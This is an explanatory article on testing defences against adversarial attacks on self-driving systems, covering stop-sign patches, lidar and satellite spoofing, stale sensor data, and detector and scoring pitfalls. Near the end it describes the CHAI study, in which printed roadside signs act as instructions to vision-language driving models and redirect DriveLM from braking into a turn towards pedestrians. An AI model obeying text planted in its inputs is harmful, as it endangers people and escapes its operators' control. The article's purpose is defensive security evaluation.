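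### What regulators require

As adopted in 2022, the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, allows virtual tests if the manufacturer shows that the simulation is credible. The assessment covers what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the system and the operating conditions. The manufacturer also has to document the simulation's assumptions and limits, validate it against real measurements and estimate the remaining uncertainty.

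The United Nations guidelines on assessing automated driving, known as the New Assessment/Test Method, use the same approach to credibility. Under these guidelines, simulation is one source of evidence alongside track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in use.

A separate UN rule, Regulation No. 155 on vehicle cybersecurity, requires manufacturers to test whether their security measures work before a vehicle type is approved, but it does not prescribe a method for validating simulations of attacks. Under the EU approach, a simulation's credibility depends on its purpose. Evidence that a simulator reproduces ordinary lane keeping would therefore not show that it reproduces a sticker on a sign or a false lidar point, let alone a defence's response to either.

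## Running the defence inside the full driving system

A simulation can reproduce a road accurately and still give misleading results if the driving stack running in it is too simple. Most attacks corrupt the output of one part of the stack, and later parts may correct the error, pass it on or make it worse. A defence adds another part to the stack. To judge it, a tester has to find out how the stack would handle the attack without the defence, and how the defence affects the parts around it.

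### Three attacks on a stop sign

Shen and colleagues ran such a test in PASS with a simple modular stack that processed 20 camera frames a second. Its tracker started a track once the detector had found the stop sign in four frames, and deleted the track after the detector had missed the sign for 40 frames in a row (two seconds).

The team tested three published attacks that hide stop signs: ShapeShifter, RP2 and SIB. The car approached a junction in 45 combinations of five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, three kinds of weather and three kinds of light. The simulator drew the ShapeShifter and RP2 signs as part of the scene. The team could not reproduce SIB, so they imitated its effect by deleting detections at the miss rates its designers had published.

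Only ShapeShifter made the car cross the stop line, and only at 10 mph, where the car did not stop in any run. Yet the attacks were very effective when measured on the detector alone. ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres. At 10 mph, RP2 and SIB each hid it in every frame of their best 50-frame stretch, though in only a little over half of all frames within 20 metres.

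Weather and light made no difference to whether the car stopped, but the detailed results don't cover all 45 combinations. They list all five speeds only for noon in sunshine, and the other weather and light conditions only at 25 mph.

The tracker settings help to explain why ShapeShifter worked only at low speed. For the car to drive through, the tracker has to delete the sign before the car reaches its braking point. The attack therefore has to hide the sign in every frame for the two seconds before that point. The planner braked at 3.4 metres per second squared, which gives these distances:

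| Speed | Braking distance | Where the attack must hide the sign in every frame |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2.9 m | from 12 m to 3 m |
| 15 mph | 6.6 m | from 20 m to 7 m |
| 20 mph | 11.8 m | from 30 m to 12 m |
| 25 mph | 18.4 m | from 41 m to 18 m |
| 30 mph | 26.4 m | from 53 m to 26 m |

At 10 mph, most of this stretch lies within the last 10 metres, where ShapeShifter almost always worked. At 15 mph, it begins 20 metres away, where the attack was less reliable. A single detection restarts the tracker's count. The calculation is simplified because a tracker can also lose a sign after the car has begun to brake, but it fits the results.

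Another version of the stack also took the sign's position from a detailed map. In that version, ShapeShifter caused no violations, even at 10 mph. A defence against ShapeShifter would therefore have prevented violations only in the stack without the map.

### The length of a run of misses

If the detector misses the sign in a share p of frames, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that it misses k given frames in a row is

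P = pᵏ

With p = 0.7, the chance of missing 5 given frames in a row is 0.17, and the chance of missing 30 is about 0.00002. A run could start at many points during an approach, so the chance of getting one somewhere is higher. In 100 frames, a run of 5 misses is almost certain, but a run of 30 has a chance of only about 1 in 2,000. The miss rate has to be about 98.3% for an even chance of missing 40 given frames in a row. This is close to the earlier estimate that an attack can succeed in 98% of frames and still not affect the tracker.

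The result depends heavily on how many missed frames the tracker allows before it deletes a track. According to Wang and colleagues, Apollo deletes a track after 6 missed frames and an older version of Autoware after 5. The limit of 40 in PASS came from a research paper. If each frame independently has a 70% chance of being missed, any given 6 frames have a 12% chance of all being missed, so a tracker with Apollo's setting would lose the sign far more often than the one in PASS. Production cars may keep a sign in memory for a different length of time.

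If the detector misses a sign in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next, because the sign's size, angle and lighting hardly change. At 30 mph and 20 frames a second, the car moves only 67 cm between frames. Suppose the detector misses 70% of frames overall, but after each miss has a 95% chance of missing the next frame too. The chance of 30 misses in a row is then 0.7 × 0.95²⁹, or about 0.16, roughly 7,000 times higher than if the misses were independent.

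Both cases have the same attack success rate per frame, so a component-level test should also report how long each run of misses lasted and how far away the sign was at the time.

### Why the same attacks failed and then succeeded

Wang and colleagues found that no attack caused a violation at 25 to 35 mph. There is some doubt about this result because their simulator deleted detections at random, whereas outdoors a detector can miss a sign many times in a row. A sign that disappeared for half a second outdoors might only flicker in the simulation, which makes a violation less likely.

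The PASS results partly address this doubt. In those tests, the detector processed successive images of the ShapeShifter and RP2 signs, so misses could cluster naturally, and RP2 still never caused a violation. But the PASS tracker was unusually slow to delete a sign. It would be better to replay the recorded detections and misses in their original order, adjusted to the speed of the simulated car.

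Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the whole vehicle. They focused on the distances at which missing the sign can still change the outcome, from the farthest point where the detector can find the sign down to the braking distance. They also accounted for how large the sign appears in the camera image as the car approaches. The table gives the share of frames in which each attack hid the sign, and the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line. FTE is another published attack.

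| Attack and detector | Hidden, all distances | Hidden, critical distances | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2, original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% at 25 mph |
| RP2 on YOLO v2, redesigned | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE on YOLO v3, original | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% at 25 and 30 mph |
| FTE on YOLO v3, redesigned | 70.4% | 65.6% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE on YOLO v5, original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% at 25, 30 and 35 mph |
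| FTE on YOLO v5, redesigned | 62.3% | 57.4% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

Violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. The original RP2 attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames and caused no violations, while the redesigned attack on YOLO v5 hid it in 62.3% and caused a violation in every run at 35 mph. The detectors and speeds differ, but ranking these attacks by their overall component scores would have put them in the wrong order.

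The effect of sign size matters when choosing test images for a defence. A sign of width L at distance D appears in the image with a width of

s = fL / D

where f is the focal length in pixels. If the car drives at a constant speed v and the camera records η frames a second, the number of frames per pixel of sign width is ηfL / (vs²). Small signs therefore dominate. As the sign grows from 30 to 416 pixels, a range that Wang and colleagues used in one comparison, it is narrower than 60 pixels in 54% of the frames. If a tester spread the sizes evenly over that range, only 8% of the test images would show such small signs. Most of the defence's score would then come from large, close signs, many of which appear after the car should have started braking.

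Two other results in the study show that the stack does not always stop an attack from causing violations. The braking distances that Wang and colleagues quote, about 15 metres at 30 mph and 20 metres at 35 mph, imply hard braking at 6 metres per second squared. When they tested the original attack on YOLO v5 at 35 mph with gentler braking, at 3.4 metres per second squared, it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. A car that brakes this gently has to start braking about 36 metres from the line, where the detector found even an untouched sign in only about a quarter of frames.

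Pedestrians were also less safe than stop signs. When the pedestrian wore a T-shirt with a published attack pattern, the simulated car hit them in 47% of runs on average. With a redesigned pattern, this rose to 82%. But the study gives no collision rate for an ordinary T-shirt, so some of these collisions might have happened without an attack.

### When a defence takes credit for the stack's work

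In the main tests by Wang and colleagues, the car stopped every time under the original attacks, even without a defence. A defence scored only at component level against those attacks therefore gets false credit. A test can show a benefit only if the undefended car sometimes fails, and for stop signs this may require one of the redesigned attacks.

A defence can also fail component-level tests but work in the full system. For example, a defence that recovers the sign in only one frame out of every 30 would fail most component-level tests, because the detector still misses the sign in 97% of frames. But if the tracker already has a track for the sign and deletes it only after 40 misses in a row, those few detections would keep the sign in the system until the car stops. With Apollo's limit of 6 misses, the same defence would be almost useless.

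The distance at which a defence helps matters just as much. If a defence recovers the sign only in the last 10 metres, it improves the component score, but a car travelling at 35 mph can't stop at the line even with hard braking.

Testers can deal with these problems by repeating the test with several stacks. They might use tracker limits of 5, 6 and 40 frames, gentle and hard braking, and a map with and without the sign. If the defence helps in only one of these stacks, testers should report which one. Recording the output of each part of the stack also helps, because the fact that the car stopped does not show whether the defence, the tracker or the map was responsible.

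Wang and colleagues called for measurements of how existing defences, especially those with mathematical guarantees, affect system-level results, but left this to future work.

### Errors that grow on the way through

A tracker can correct scattered misses, but it can also turn small errors into large ones. Suppose an attack shifts the apparent position of a car in the next lane by 10 cm per frame, always towards the test vehicle. At 20 frames a second, the tracker will estimate a sideways speed of 2 metres per second. If the predictor extends this motion over three seconds, it will place the other car 6 metres to the side, more than the width of a lane. A consistency check that tolerates 20 cm of movement between frames would not raise an alarm.

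To trace such effects, Zhang and colleagues developed the System Error Propagation Graph, a diagram that links attacks to errors in parts of the stack, and those errors to physical results such as a collision. Each link has a condition that must hold before the error can pass. One such condition concerns the error's continuity, or how reliably the attack causes it from frame to frame. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames gets at most a medium rating, which is enough to mislead the tracker but not the predictor. However, the tracker may fill the gaps and raise the rating to high, letting the error reach the predictor.

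The worked example is a lidar-spoofing attack that creates a false vehicle. The false vehicle triggers hard braking directly only if it appears very close to the car, and attackers find it difficult to create one within 5 metres of a modern lidar. The graph also contains an indirect path through the tracker and the predictor, for which a moving false vehicle farther away is enough. A defence that rejects only nearby false objects would leave this easier path open.

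The graph can help testers decide which attacks to try, but it cannot estimate how often a defence will fail. Researchers draw it by hand, mostly from published papers. Fifteen specialists each reviewed a graph of a paper they had written or knew well. For each aspect of correctness, at least 90% rated the graph correct or largely correct, but only 53% were satisfied with its treatment of uncertainty.

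Zhang and colleagues also tested some of the paths on recorded driving data. In one experiment, they changed a detected object's label from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker started a new track for the supposed motorcycle and dropped the car's track, along with its history. The new track was too short for the predictor to use, so the stack had no prediction for a real car nearby. The detector found the object throughout, so a defence judged only on missed objects would have received a perfect score. Apollo and Autoware also use object types in tracking, but the experiment did not run either.

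### Safeguards missing from a research stack

A simplified stack can also exaggerate the effect of an attack. Researchers often connect a detector, a tracker and a predictor and treat the result as a driving system. Zhang and colleagues warn that this leaves out design choices that affect how errors pass from one module to the next.

Apollo, for example, has a neural-network predictor that earlier studies had shown to be vulnerable, but it uses this predictor only when the other vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, Apollo's predictions rely mainly on the lanes. Apollo also smooths the paths of tracked objects and may make no prediction for an object that hardly moves. One published attack used small perception errors to make a parked car appear about to drive off. That attack would fail in Apollo, which would make no prediction for the parked car. A defence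 tested against the attack in a simplified stack would therefore seem valuable but would add nothing to Apollo.

Complete stacks are therefore better for the final simulated test, though simple ones make it easier to find out why something happened. A full-stack result applies only to the version and settings tested.

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, showed the effect of such safeguards using software they had not written. They placed attack patterns in the simulated streets to test TCP, NEAT and Rails, three driving systems from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving software. All three systems use a learned model to choose actions from camera images, and the team did not change their code. Some patterns aimed to stop the car, and others to steer it out of its lane or past a turn.

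The stopping attacks worked on all three systems. TCP did not stop for a pattern of random noise, so the attack pattern itself caused the effect. The steering attacks initially failed on all three systems. They changed the direction the model chose, but the car did not follow the new direction.

The reason was the ordinary software that runs after the model. TCP and NEAT receive a series of satellite-navigation points along the route. If the model's path heads too far from the next point, a fixed rule steers the car towards that point instead. When Wong and colleagues replaced the model's output with a constant left turn, the car still stayed in its lane. Under attack, TCP left the lane only after they disabled its rules. Even then, NEAT kept to the turn, probably because its steering controller damped the small change that the pattern caused. For TCP, the rules alone made steering attacks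 impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

A defence that protected TCP's vision model from these steering attacks would have prevented no lane departures. A tester would have to disable the rules to measure the defence's own effect, then enable them again to find out whether it adds anything to the complete system. The rules did not prevent the stopping attacks, presumably because they check the car's direction but not whether it has a reason to stop.

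Fixed rules also have weaknesses. The attacker in this study could not alter satellite positioning data, but a rule that relies on that data might help an attacker who can. Wong and colleagues also cite evidence that such rules cause driving errors even without an attack. Their tests covered only two places in one town, and they turned off lighting effects on the patterns because simulated daylight had bleached the colours. The results show that later software can override a misled model's output, but not how often it would do so on real roads.

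### How a defence can disturb the stack

A defence that recognises every attack can still make the car less safe if it delays data, removes real objects or changes the data that other parts of the driving system expect.

Delays are especially harmful when the driving system combines several sensors. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker inside the vehicle's network who makes old sensor data appear new. Its measurements also show how outdated data affects sensor fusion, whatever made the data outdated.

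In tests of MVXNet, a detector that combines camera and lidar data, on recordings with about ten lidar scans a second, delaying the lidar by one frame reduced the average precision for cars from 84.1 to 9.7. Average precision is a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed objects and false detections. Delaying the camera had almost no effect. For BEVFusion, a newer detector, a one-frame lidar delay reduced the score from 88.8 to 30.5, and delaying both sensors by one frame reduced it to 9.6. The detectors did not miss all of these cars, because the score also falls when a detector places a car too far from its true position, as happens when it uses old data.

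Tracking had a different weakness: it was much less accurate when the two sensors were out of step. With a three-frame camera delay, one tracking model's accuracy fell by 73%. When both sensors had the same five-frame delay, accuracy fell by only 1.4%, but when their delays varied at random, it fell by 60.5%. Delaying the lidar to match a slow camera-cleaning step would keep the two streams aligned, but the BEVFusion result shows that a detector can still perform much worse when both are out of date.

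How far these results apply to a defence depends on how it handles timestamps. Fusion software typically uses timestamps to pair camera and lidar frames. If a cleaning step keeps each image's capture time, the software can still pair the frames correctly, although it may have to wait for the slower frame or discard it. If the step instead records the time it finished processing, the software will treat old images as new, and the defence will have accidentally recreated the attack. A tester should check which time the step records before looking at any driving results.

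Shahriar and colleagues also ran their attack in Autoware with the AWSIM simulator. In one scene, the car failed to register an oncoming truck at a junction and hit it head-on. In another, it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. Stale data also led the tracker to treat one object as two and made the car's estimated position drift. The team reported no failure rate over many runs and did not test a real vehicle. The demonstrations are still useful for planning tests because they show that stale data can cause both a collision and unnecessary braking.

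The team also proposed a defence that measures how well successive camera and lidar frames match. On two sets of recordings, it scored 0.97 and 0.99 for constant delays, and 0.92 and 0.88 for random delays. A score of 1 means perfect separation of normal and attacked data, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The team tested it only on recorded data, not in Autoware, so nobody knows whether it would have raised the alarm early enough to avoid the truck, or whether its processing would have delayed the fusion it was meant to protect.

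A defence can also remove real objects, since some defences clean suspicious areas of an image or discard detections that another sensor does not confirm. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss a real pedestrian in 5% of frames, independently of each other. If the driving system accepts a detection from either sensor, it misses the pedestrian in 0.25% of frames. If a defence requires both sensors to agree, the figure rises to 9.75%. The stricter rule removes more false objects, but it also lets an attacker hide a real one by misleading only one sensor. A defence against false objects therefore also needs testing against attacks that hide real ones.

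The rest of the stack may also depend on details that a defence changes. A retrained detector might find the same objects but switch their labels more often between "truck" and "car", which could break their tracks. Deleting suspicious lidar points might remove some that localization needs to match the road to the map. Zhang and colleagues point out that a position error can then affect detection, prediction and planning, because all three use the car's estimated position.

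Simulated trips without any attack can reveal many of these problems. The tester should run the stack with and without the defence and compare the age of the data when it reaches fusion, the number of broken tracks, the position error and the point at which the car starts to brake. These figures can get worse even if the car completes every trip without a collision, and the lost safety margin may matter only at a busier junction.

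### Fewer places to check an end-to-end system

End-to-end systems lack most of the intermediate outputs that a defence can inspect in a modular system, though some designs leave more to inspect than others. NEAT produces a list of points for the car to follow, and a rule can check those points before the controller acts on them. Rails produces steering, throttle and brake commands directly, which leaves less to inspect. Closed-loop tests are therefore the main way to judge end-to-end systems. *AD²* (2026) uses them to compare these systems with and without attacks.

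Vision-language models, which process images and text together, add another difficulty. Some researchers use them to choose driving actions and explain the choice in words, but *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) showed that such a model may treat the text on a roadside sign as an instruction. The paper tested misleading signs on models for driving, drone landing and aerial tracking, and on a real robotic vehicle.

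The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports that the attack succeeded in 81.8% of tests with DriveLM, a vision-language driving system, and in more than 87% of physical tests with the robotic vehicle. In one example, DriveLM normally braked for pedestrians, but its decision changed to a left turn when a sign carried that instruction. The DriveLM figure appears to count changed decisions, not collisions, so it does not measure how often a complete car would have hit someone.

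The model still recognised the pedestrians when it decided to turn, so a defence that checks whether the system detected every pedestrian would have found nothing wrong. The error arose between recognising the danger and choosing the action, and an end-to-end model may have no separate output at that point for a defence to check. The model's written explanation is not a reliable substitute, because in this example it gave a plausible reason for the turn.

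Running in a closed loop did not weaken the attack in the drone tests either. Misleading signs made a drone choose an unsafe landing place in 68.1% of cases in one simulated test and 92% in a closed-loop simulation. The two tests may differ in other ways, but the results suggest that a full-system test won't always make an attack look weaker the way it did with the stop signs.

Burbano and colleagues proposed filtering text in images, training models not to obey it, and authenticating instructions. Each defence could disturb normal driving, because a car has to obey some text, such as a temporary "road closed" sign. A test of a text filter should therefore include both misleading signs and genuine signs with unusual wording.

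Another option is to check the model's output with a separate component that does not read text. For example, a lidar-based obstacle detector could block a turn towards a pedestrian regardless of the sign's text, much as TCP's route rules overrode its misled model's output. This would restore one of the checkpoints of a modular system, but the detector would need its own tests against spoofing, delay and false obstacles.

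## Measuring false alarms, reactions and resistance to informed attackers

A defence can work smoothly with the rest of the driving stack and still make a car less safe. It may raise alarms when nobody is attacking, respond to a real attack in a dangerous way, or fail against an attacker who has studied it.

### Four sets of runs

The smallest useful experiment for judging a defence uses the same four combinations of attack and defence that help to check a simulator. Each combination, or cell, has the same routes, speeds, traffic and weather, so only the attack and the defence differ.

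| | Defence off | Defence on |
|---|---|---|
| **No attack** | How the car normally drives | What the defence costs: false alarms, needless braking, longer or unfinished trips |
| **Attack** | How much harm the attack does | How much harm remains, how soon the alarm comes, how the reaction ends |

In every test condition, the tester records collisions, traffic violations, completed trips, trip time and ride comfort. Suppose a trip counts as a failure if the car hits something, breaks a traffic rule or doesn't arrive. Without an attack, the car fails on 2% of trips with the defence off and 3% with it on. Under attack, it fails on 42% with the defence off and 10% with it on. The attack therefore adds 40 percentage points to the failure rate of an undefended car. The defence prevents 32 of those points but adds one point on ordinary trips, so it reduces failures overall only if attackers target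 more than about 3% of trips, which is far more than most cars are likely to face.

The attack-free runs with the defence off are easy to skip, but a car can drive badly without any help from an attacker. *ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on driving models that process images and language, therefore counts only the excess deviation:

eₜ = (deviation at step t under attack) − (deviation at step t in the normal run)

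An attack succeeds if the average of eₜ over several consecutive steps exceeds a threshold. We average over several steps because a high value at a single step could be noise, and an average over the whole trip could hide a short but serious swerve.

### Scoring a trip

Tests in the CARLA simulator often use a single driving score, which is

driving score = R × P

where R is the percentage of the route that the car completes and P is a penalty factor that starts at 1. Under the rules that *AD²* used, each collision with a pedestrian multiplies P by 0.5, each collision with a vehicle by 0.6 and each red-light violation by 0.7. A car that finishes its route but hits two vehicles scores 36.

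A cautious car and a dangerous one can get the same score. A car that stops for good halfway along the route without hitting anything scores 50, and so does a car that finishes the route after hitting a pedestrian. Many defences respond to an alarm by stopping, so a paper should report R and each type of violation separately. Violations alone are misleading too. In one of the *AD²* attack runs, the car got stuck after about 3 metres and still had a perfect penalty factor of 1.

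Comfort scores can favour a stationary car even more strongly. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) examined Bench2Drive, a widely used set of 220 CARLA routes. Its comfort measure checks acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) in each one-second segment of a trip. A parked car passes every check, while errors in the code made moving cars fail almost all the time. Across eight driving systems, the correlation between comfort score and time spent stationary was 0.97. VAD, which had the best comfort score, was stationary 48% of the time.

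A defence that often stopped the car would therefore appear to make the ride more comfortable. Correcting the code reduced the correlation only to 0.66. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues reduced it to 0.06 by scoring comfort over equal distances instead of equal times. Faster systems still tended to be less comfortable, so a defence that slows the car may improve even the distance-based score. Testers should report speed and stationary time alongside the comfort score.

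They also found that Bench2Drive's standard controller sometimes overrode the driving system's steering and steered towards the next point on the route. On a ten-route subset, a driving system called UniAD scored 53 with this help and 20 without it. A program that ignored its sensors, drove at a constant speed and steered along the route scored 49. Like TCP's route rules, such a controller could hide whether a defence against steering attacks works.

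### AD²: a detector for manipulated camera images

*AD²* tested attacks on two end-to-end driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in a closed loop. The simulated attacks were sound that blurs the camera image, electromagnetic interference that adds coloured strips, and small pixel changes that create ghost objects. Each attack altered every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame. The table shows some of the driving scores on the single 1,130-metre route.

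| Attack | Frames altered | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 74 |
| Blur | Every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur | Every 4th | 18 | 26 |
| Blur | Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Coloured strips, severe | Every frame | 0.3 | 60 |
| Coloured strips, severe | Every 4th | 100 | 13 |

Constant blur was clearly harmful. The other results are harder to interpret because each score appears to come from one run. Interfuser ran out of time after 74% of the route when nobody attacked it, yet it finished the route in 16 of the 18 attacked runs. The researchers attribute the timeout to slow driving and unnecessary stops caused by Interfuser's built-in safety controller. The attacks may have changed when it stopped, or the simulated traffic may have varied between runs.

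The detector uses a small neural network to look for inconsistencies between images from three cameras with overlapping views, and between the latest set of images and the previous one. It then labels the latest set as normal or as one of the three attacks. The researchers trained it on 11,210 pairs of image sets from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another. It labelled all the test pairs correctly, compared with 98.1% for the best competing method, and took 0.16 ms per decision on a workstation graphics card.

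The perfect score applies only to types of attack that the detector was trained on. Two methods that looked for unusual images without being trained on the attacks reached only about 40% accuracy, which is what a program would get by labelling everything normal. This suggests unfamiliar attacks could be much harder to detect.

The detector also never ran while a car was driving, so both cells with the defence on are empty. The researchers leave the car's reaction to an alarm for later work and suggest switching to a backup controller that could, for example, park safely. Nobody knows how many of the collisions in the attack runs this switch would have prevented.

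### From false alarms per frame to false alarms per hour

A false-alarm rate that is low on test images can still be too high for a car. At 10 frames a second, a detector checks 36,000 frames an hour. If it raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them, the car has 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds.

If errors are independent, reacting only after three alarms in a row would reduce needless reactions to about one every 28,000 hours, because the chance that three given frames all cause false alarms is 0.001³.

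But false alarms can cluster, just as missed detections do. Suppose the overall rate is still 0.1%, but after each false alarm there is an 80% chance of another in the next frame. The 36 false alarms then come in about seven clusters an hour, averaging five frames each. Since 64% of the clusters last at least three frames, the car reacts needlessly 4.6 times an hour, or once every 13 minutes. In the first case, the rule removed almost all false reactions, although the rate per frame was the same. A paper should therefore report false alarms per hour or per kilometre of continuous driving, after applying whatever rule the car would use.

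Researchers should also report how much normal driving a test included. The *AD²* detector raised no false alarms on 1,780 image pairs labelled normal. The usual calculation for error-free tests puts the upper limit on its true false alarm rate at about 0.17% per decision, with 95% confidence. At the simulation's 20 frames a second, that limit would mean about 120 false alarms an hour. The true rate may be far lower, but the test is too small to show it. Some of the pairs also contained an altered earlier image, so fewer than 1,780 represent ordinary driving.

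Waiting for three alarms in a row would also miss an attack on every fourth frame, even if the detector recognised every altered frame. Blurring images at that rate cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 18. Reacting to any three alarms within 12 frames would remove this weakness, and if errors are independent, the car would react needlessly about once in 500 hours.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

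A tester should compare the time to detection with the distance left to brake. If the car is a distance D from a hazard when the attack begins, the time available for detecting the attack and starting to brake is

t = (D − v²/2a) / v

where v is the speed and a the deceleration. With a hazard 40 metres away and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car at 30 mph has 2.0 seconds. At 45 mph it has only 0.55 seconds. Any processing delay uses up part of this time.

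Suppose the detector processes 10 frames a second and has an independent 50% chance of recognising each attacked frame. The first alarm takes two frames on average, but three alarms in a row take 14 frames, or 1.4 seconds. That average is within the limit at 30 mph but far beyond it at 45 mph. Even at 30 mph, about one attack in five would go undetected for more than two seconds. The tester therefore needs the whole range of detection times, not just the average, and the share of attacks detected too late for the vehicle to stop.

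### What the car does after an alarm

Even a timely, correct alarm may not protect the car. In the doctoral dissertation *Security Challenges and Defense Opportunities of Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Shen (2022) used recorded drives to test a defence against false satellite positions. On one highway recording, the defence detected every attack. But when the car responded only by braking hard, more than 75% of the attacks still pushed it at least 1.9 metres sideways, because it kept steering by the false position as it slowed.

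The simplest reaction is to warn the driver, but a robotaxi has none. Shen uses 2.5 seconds as the average time a driver takes to react to a road hazard, and a car at 60 mph covers 67 metres in that time. Frequent false alarms may also lead drivers to ignore the warning.

The car could instead stop using the suspect sensor, but a check that compares two sensors shows only that they disagree. If the car drops the wrong one, it will rely entirely on the false data. Even if it drops the right one, it has fewer sensors for driving, and its fusion software has to work without that sensor's data.

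Switching to a simpler controller has its own problems. Some proposed recovery methods ignore the attacked sensor and calculate the car's position from its steering and speed. Errors in this calculation build up quickly. On one recording with many turns, Shen measured an average position error of 1.08 metres within one second. Part of that error may be along the road, but a car in an ordinary lane may touch the line after drifting only 0.7 metres sideways. Interfuser's safety controller, which may have reduced the harm from some attacks, made the car too slow to finish its route in normal traffic.

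A stationary car can be a hazard, even though stopping seems the safest choice. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped because of what police called a "system malfunction". Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries. A power outage had also caused many Waymo cars to stop in San Francisco in December 2025.

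The article doesn't mention a security alarm in either incident, but a defence that stops the car could have the same result. Baidu operates more than 1,000 robotaxis. If 1,000 cars each drove ten hours a day and stopped needlessly once every 500 hours, the fleet would average 20 needless stops a day. A shared cause, such as a faulty software update or a disturbance to satellite signals, could stop many cars at once.

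An attacker may even want the car to stop or, as Shen and colleagues add in their survey, to hand over to a human operator. A test of the reaction should therefore include traffic behind the car and record where the car stopped, how long it blocked the lane and whether it could continue without help.

### LD³: checking the car's position against the lane lines

Shen's defence, LD³, protects the localization of Level 4 cars. These cars usually estimate their position by combining satellite navigation with lidar and motion sensors. The FusionRipper attack can defeat this combination with false satellite signals, which many researchers had expected it to withstand. The attack shifts the estimated position sideways, and the car drives out of its lane while correcting for the imaginary error.

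LD³ uses a camera that the car already has. Lane-detection software measures how far the car is from the centre of its lane, and the defence compares this distance with the one that the localization system reports. It keeps a running total of the disagreement:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + |Mᵢ − Lᵢ| − b)

Mᵢ is the distance from the lane centre according to localization, Lᵢ is the same distance according to the camera, and b is the disagreement that the defence tolerates. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold τ. Shen set b to 0.6 metres and τ to 0.1. A disagreement of 0.5 metres never triggers the alarm, 0.65 metres triggers it at the third measurement, and 0.8 metres triggers it immediately.

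After an alarm, the car brakes to a stop in its lane. Shen rejected pulling over or driving on because both require an accurate position. Steering by the camera alone was also risky, since the attacker might have altered the lane markings instead of the satellite signal. LD³ therefore combines both sources but gives less weight to the one that has recently placed the car farther from the lane centre. If one source has accumulated four times as much deviation as the other, it gets roughly a quarter of the influence, leaving aside each source's own accuracy estimate.

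On 562 attack traces made from recorded drives, LD³ raised no false alarms and detected every attack, on average before the false position was 0.5 metres off. With the full reaction, the car always stopped inside its lane, although it briefly crossed the line in four highway cases. For comparison, Shen tested SAVIOR, a check designed for drones and small ground robots that predicts the vehicle's motion from its controls. It did only slightly better than random guessing, because cars are harder to model and an error of half a metre can already be dangerous.

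These detection results may be somewhat inflated, because Shen chose b and τ using the same recordings. A separate night-time drive of about 25 km also produced no false alarms, but that is only far enough to rule out rates above about one false alarm every 8 km.

The next tests were closed-loop and used the SVL simulator with the Apollo driving stack. The table shows the largest sideways deviation in metres, averaged over ten runs, and how the runs ended. "Braking only" means that the car braked in response to the alarm but kept steering by the false position.

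| Road | Touches lane line at | Attack, no defence | Attack, braking only | Attack, full LD³ | No attack, LD³ on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, low speed | 0.83 | 7.94, off the road | 1.69, stopped across the line | 0.47, stopped in lane | 0.07 |
| Straight, high speed | 0.83 | 7.93, off the road | 1.64, stopped across the line | 0.69, stopped in lane | 0.07 |
| City, straight | 1.00 | 1.84, hit a tree or barrier | 1.02, hit the kerb | 0.67, stopped in lane | 0.14 |
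| City, curved | 0.75 | 0.97, hit the lane divider | 0.90, hit the lane divider | 0.43, stopped in lane | 0.31 |

The two defended versions raised the same alarms, but only the full version kept the car in its lane, which is strong evidence that the reaction matters. The set-up was simplified because SVL lacked the lidar maps that Apollo's normal localization needs. The researchers instead gave Apollo exact positions and added the attack's errors to them, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) also explain in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*.

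The team then tested LD³ on a car-sized chassis in a car park, at 2 and 4 metres per second. With LD³, the attacked vehicle's maximum deviation averaged 0.36 metres, and it stopped within 0.1 metres of the lane centre. Without LD³, it deviated by more than 2 metres before someone pressed the emergency stop. Because the lane detector in that driving stack was unsuitable, the team took lane positions from a map and the vehicle's true position. The test therefore covered the comparison and the reaction but not the camera.

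Neither the simulation results nor the chassis test results include runs with both the attack and the defence off. With LD³ on and no attack, all the simulated runs reached their destination, so the defence caused no obvious trouble. But on the curved city road the car strayed 0.31 metres from the lane centre, and without a baseline run that had neither attack nor defence, it is unclear whether the curve or the defence was responsible.

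### Attackers who know the defence

The main tests of LD³ and the *AD²* detector used attacks that were not designed to evade them. A defence can score 100% on such attacks by detecting a feature that the attacker could easily remove. *AD²* acknowledges the problem and cites a study in which Carlini and Wagner evaded ten published methods for detecting manipulated images.

Demontis and colleagues describe attackers by their goal, their knowledge and their capabilities. For an adaptive attack, the tester should assume that the attacker knows the detection method, the trained model, the thresholds and what the car does after an alarm. A manufacturer cannot rely on secrecy, because attackers can buy a car and study its software. The tester can still limit the attacker to realistic capabilities, because knowing a threshold does not make an attacker's laser more precise.

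The attacker's goal also matters because it determines what counts as success. An attacker who wants a collision will try to avoid triggering an alarm, while one who wants to block a road will try to trigger one. A defence that works well against the first attacker may help the second.

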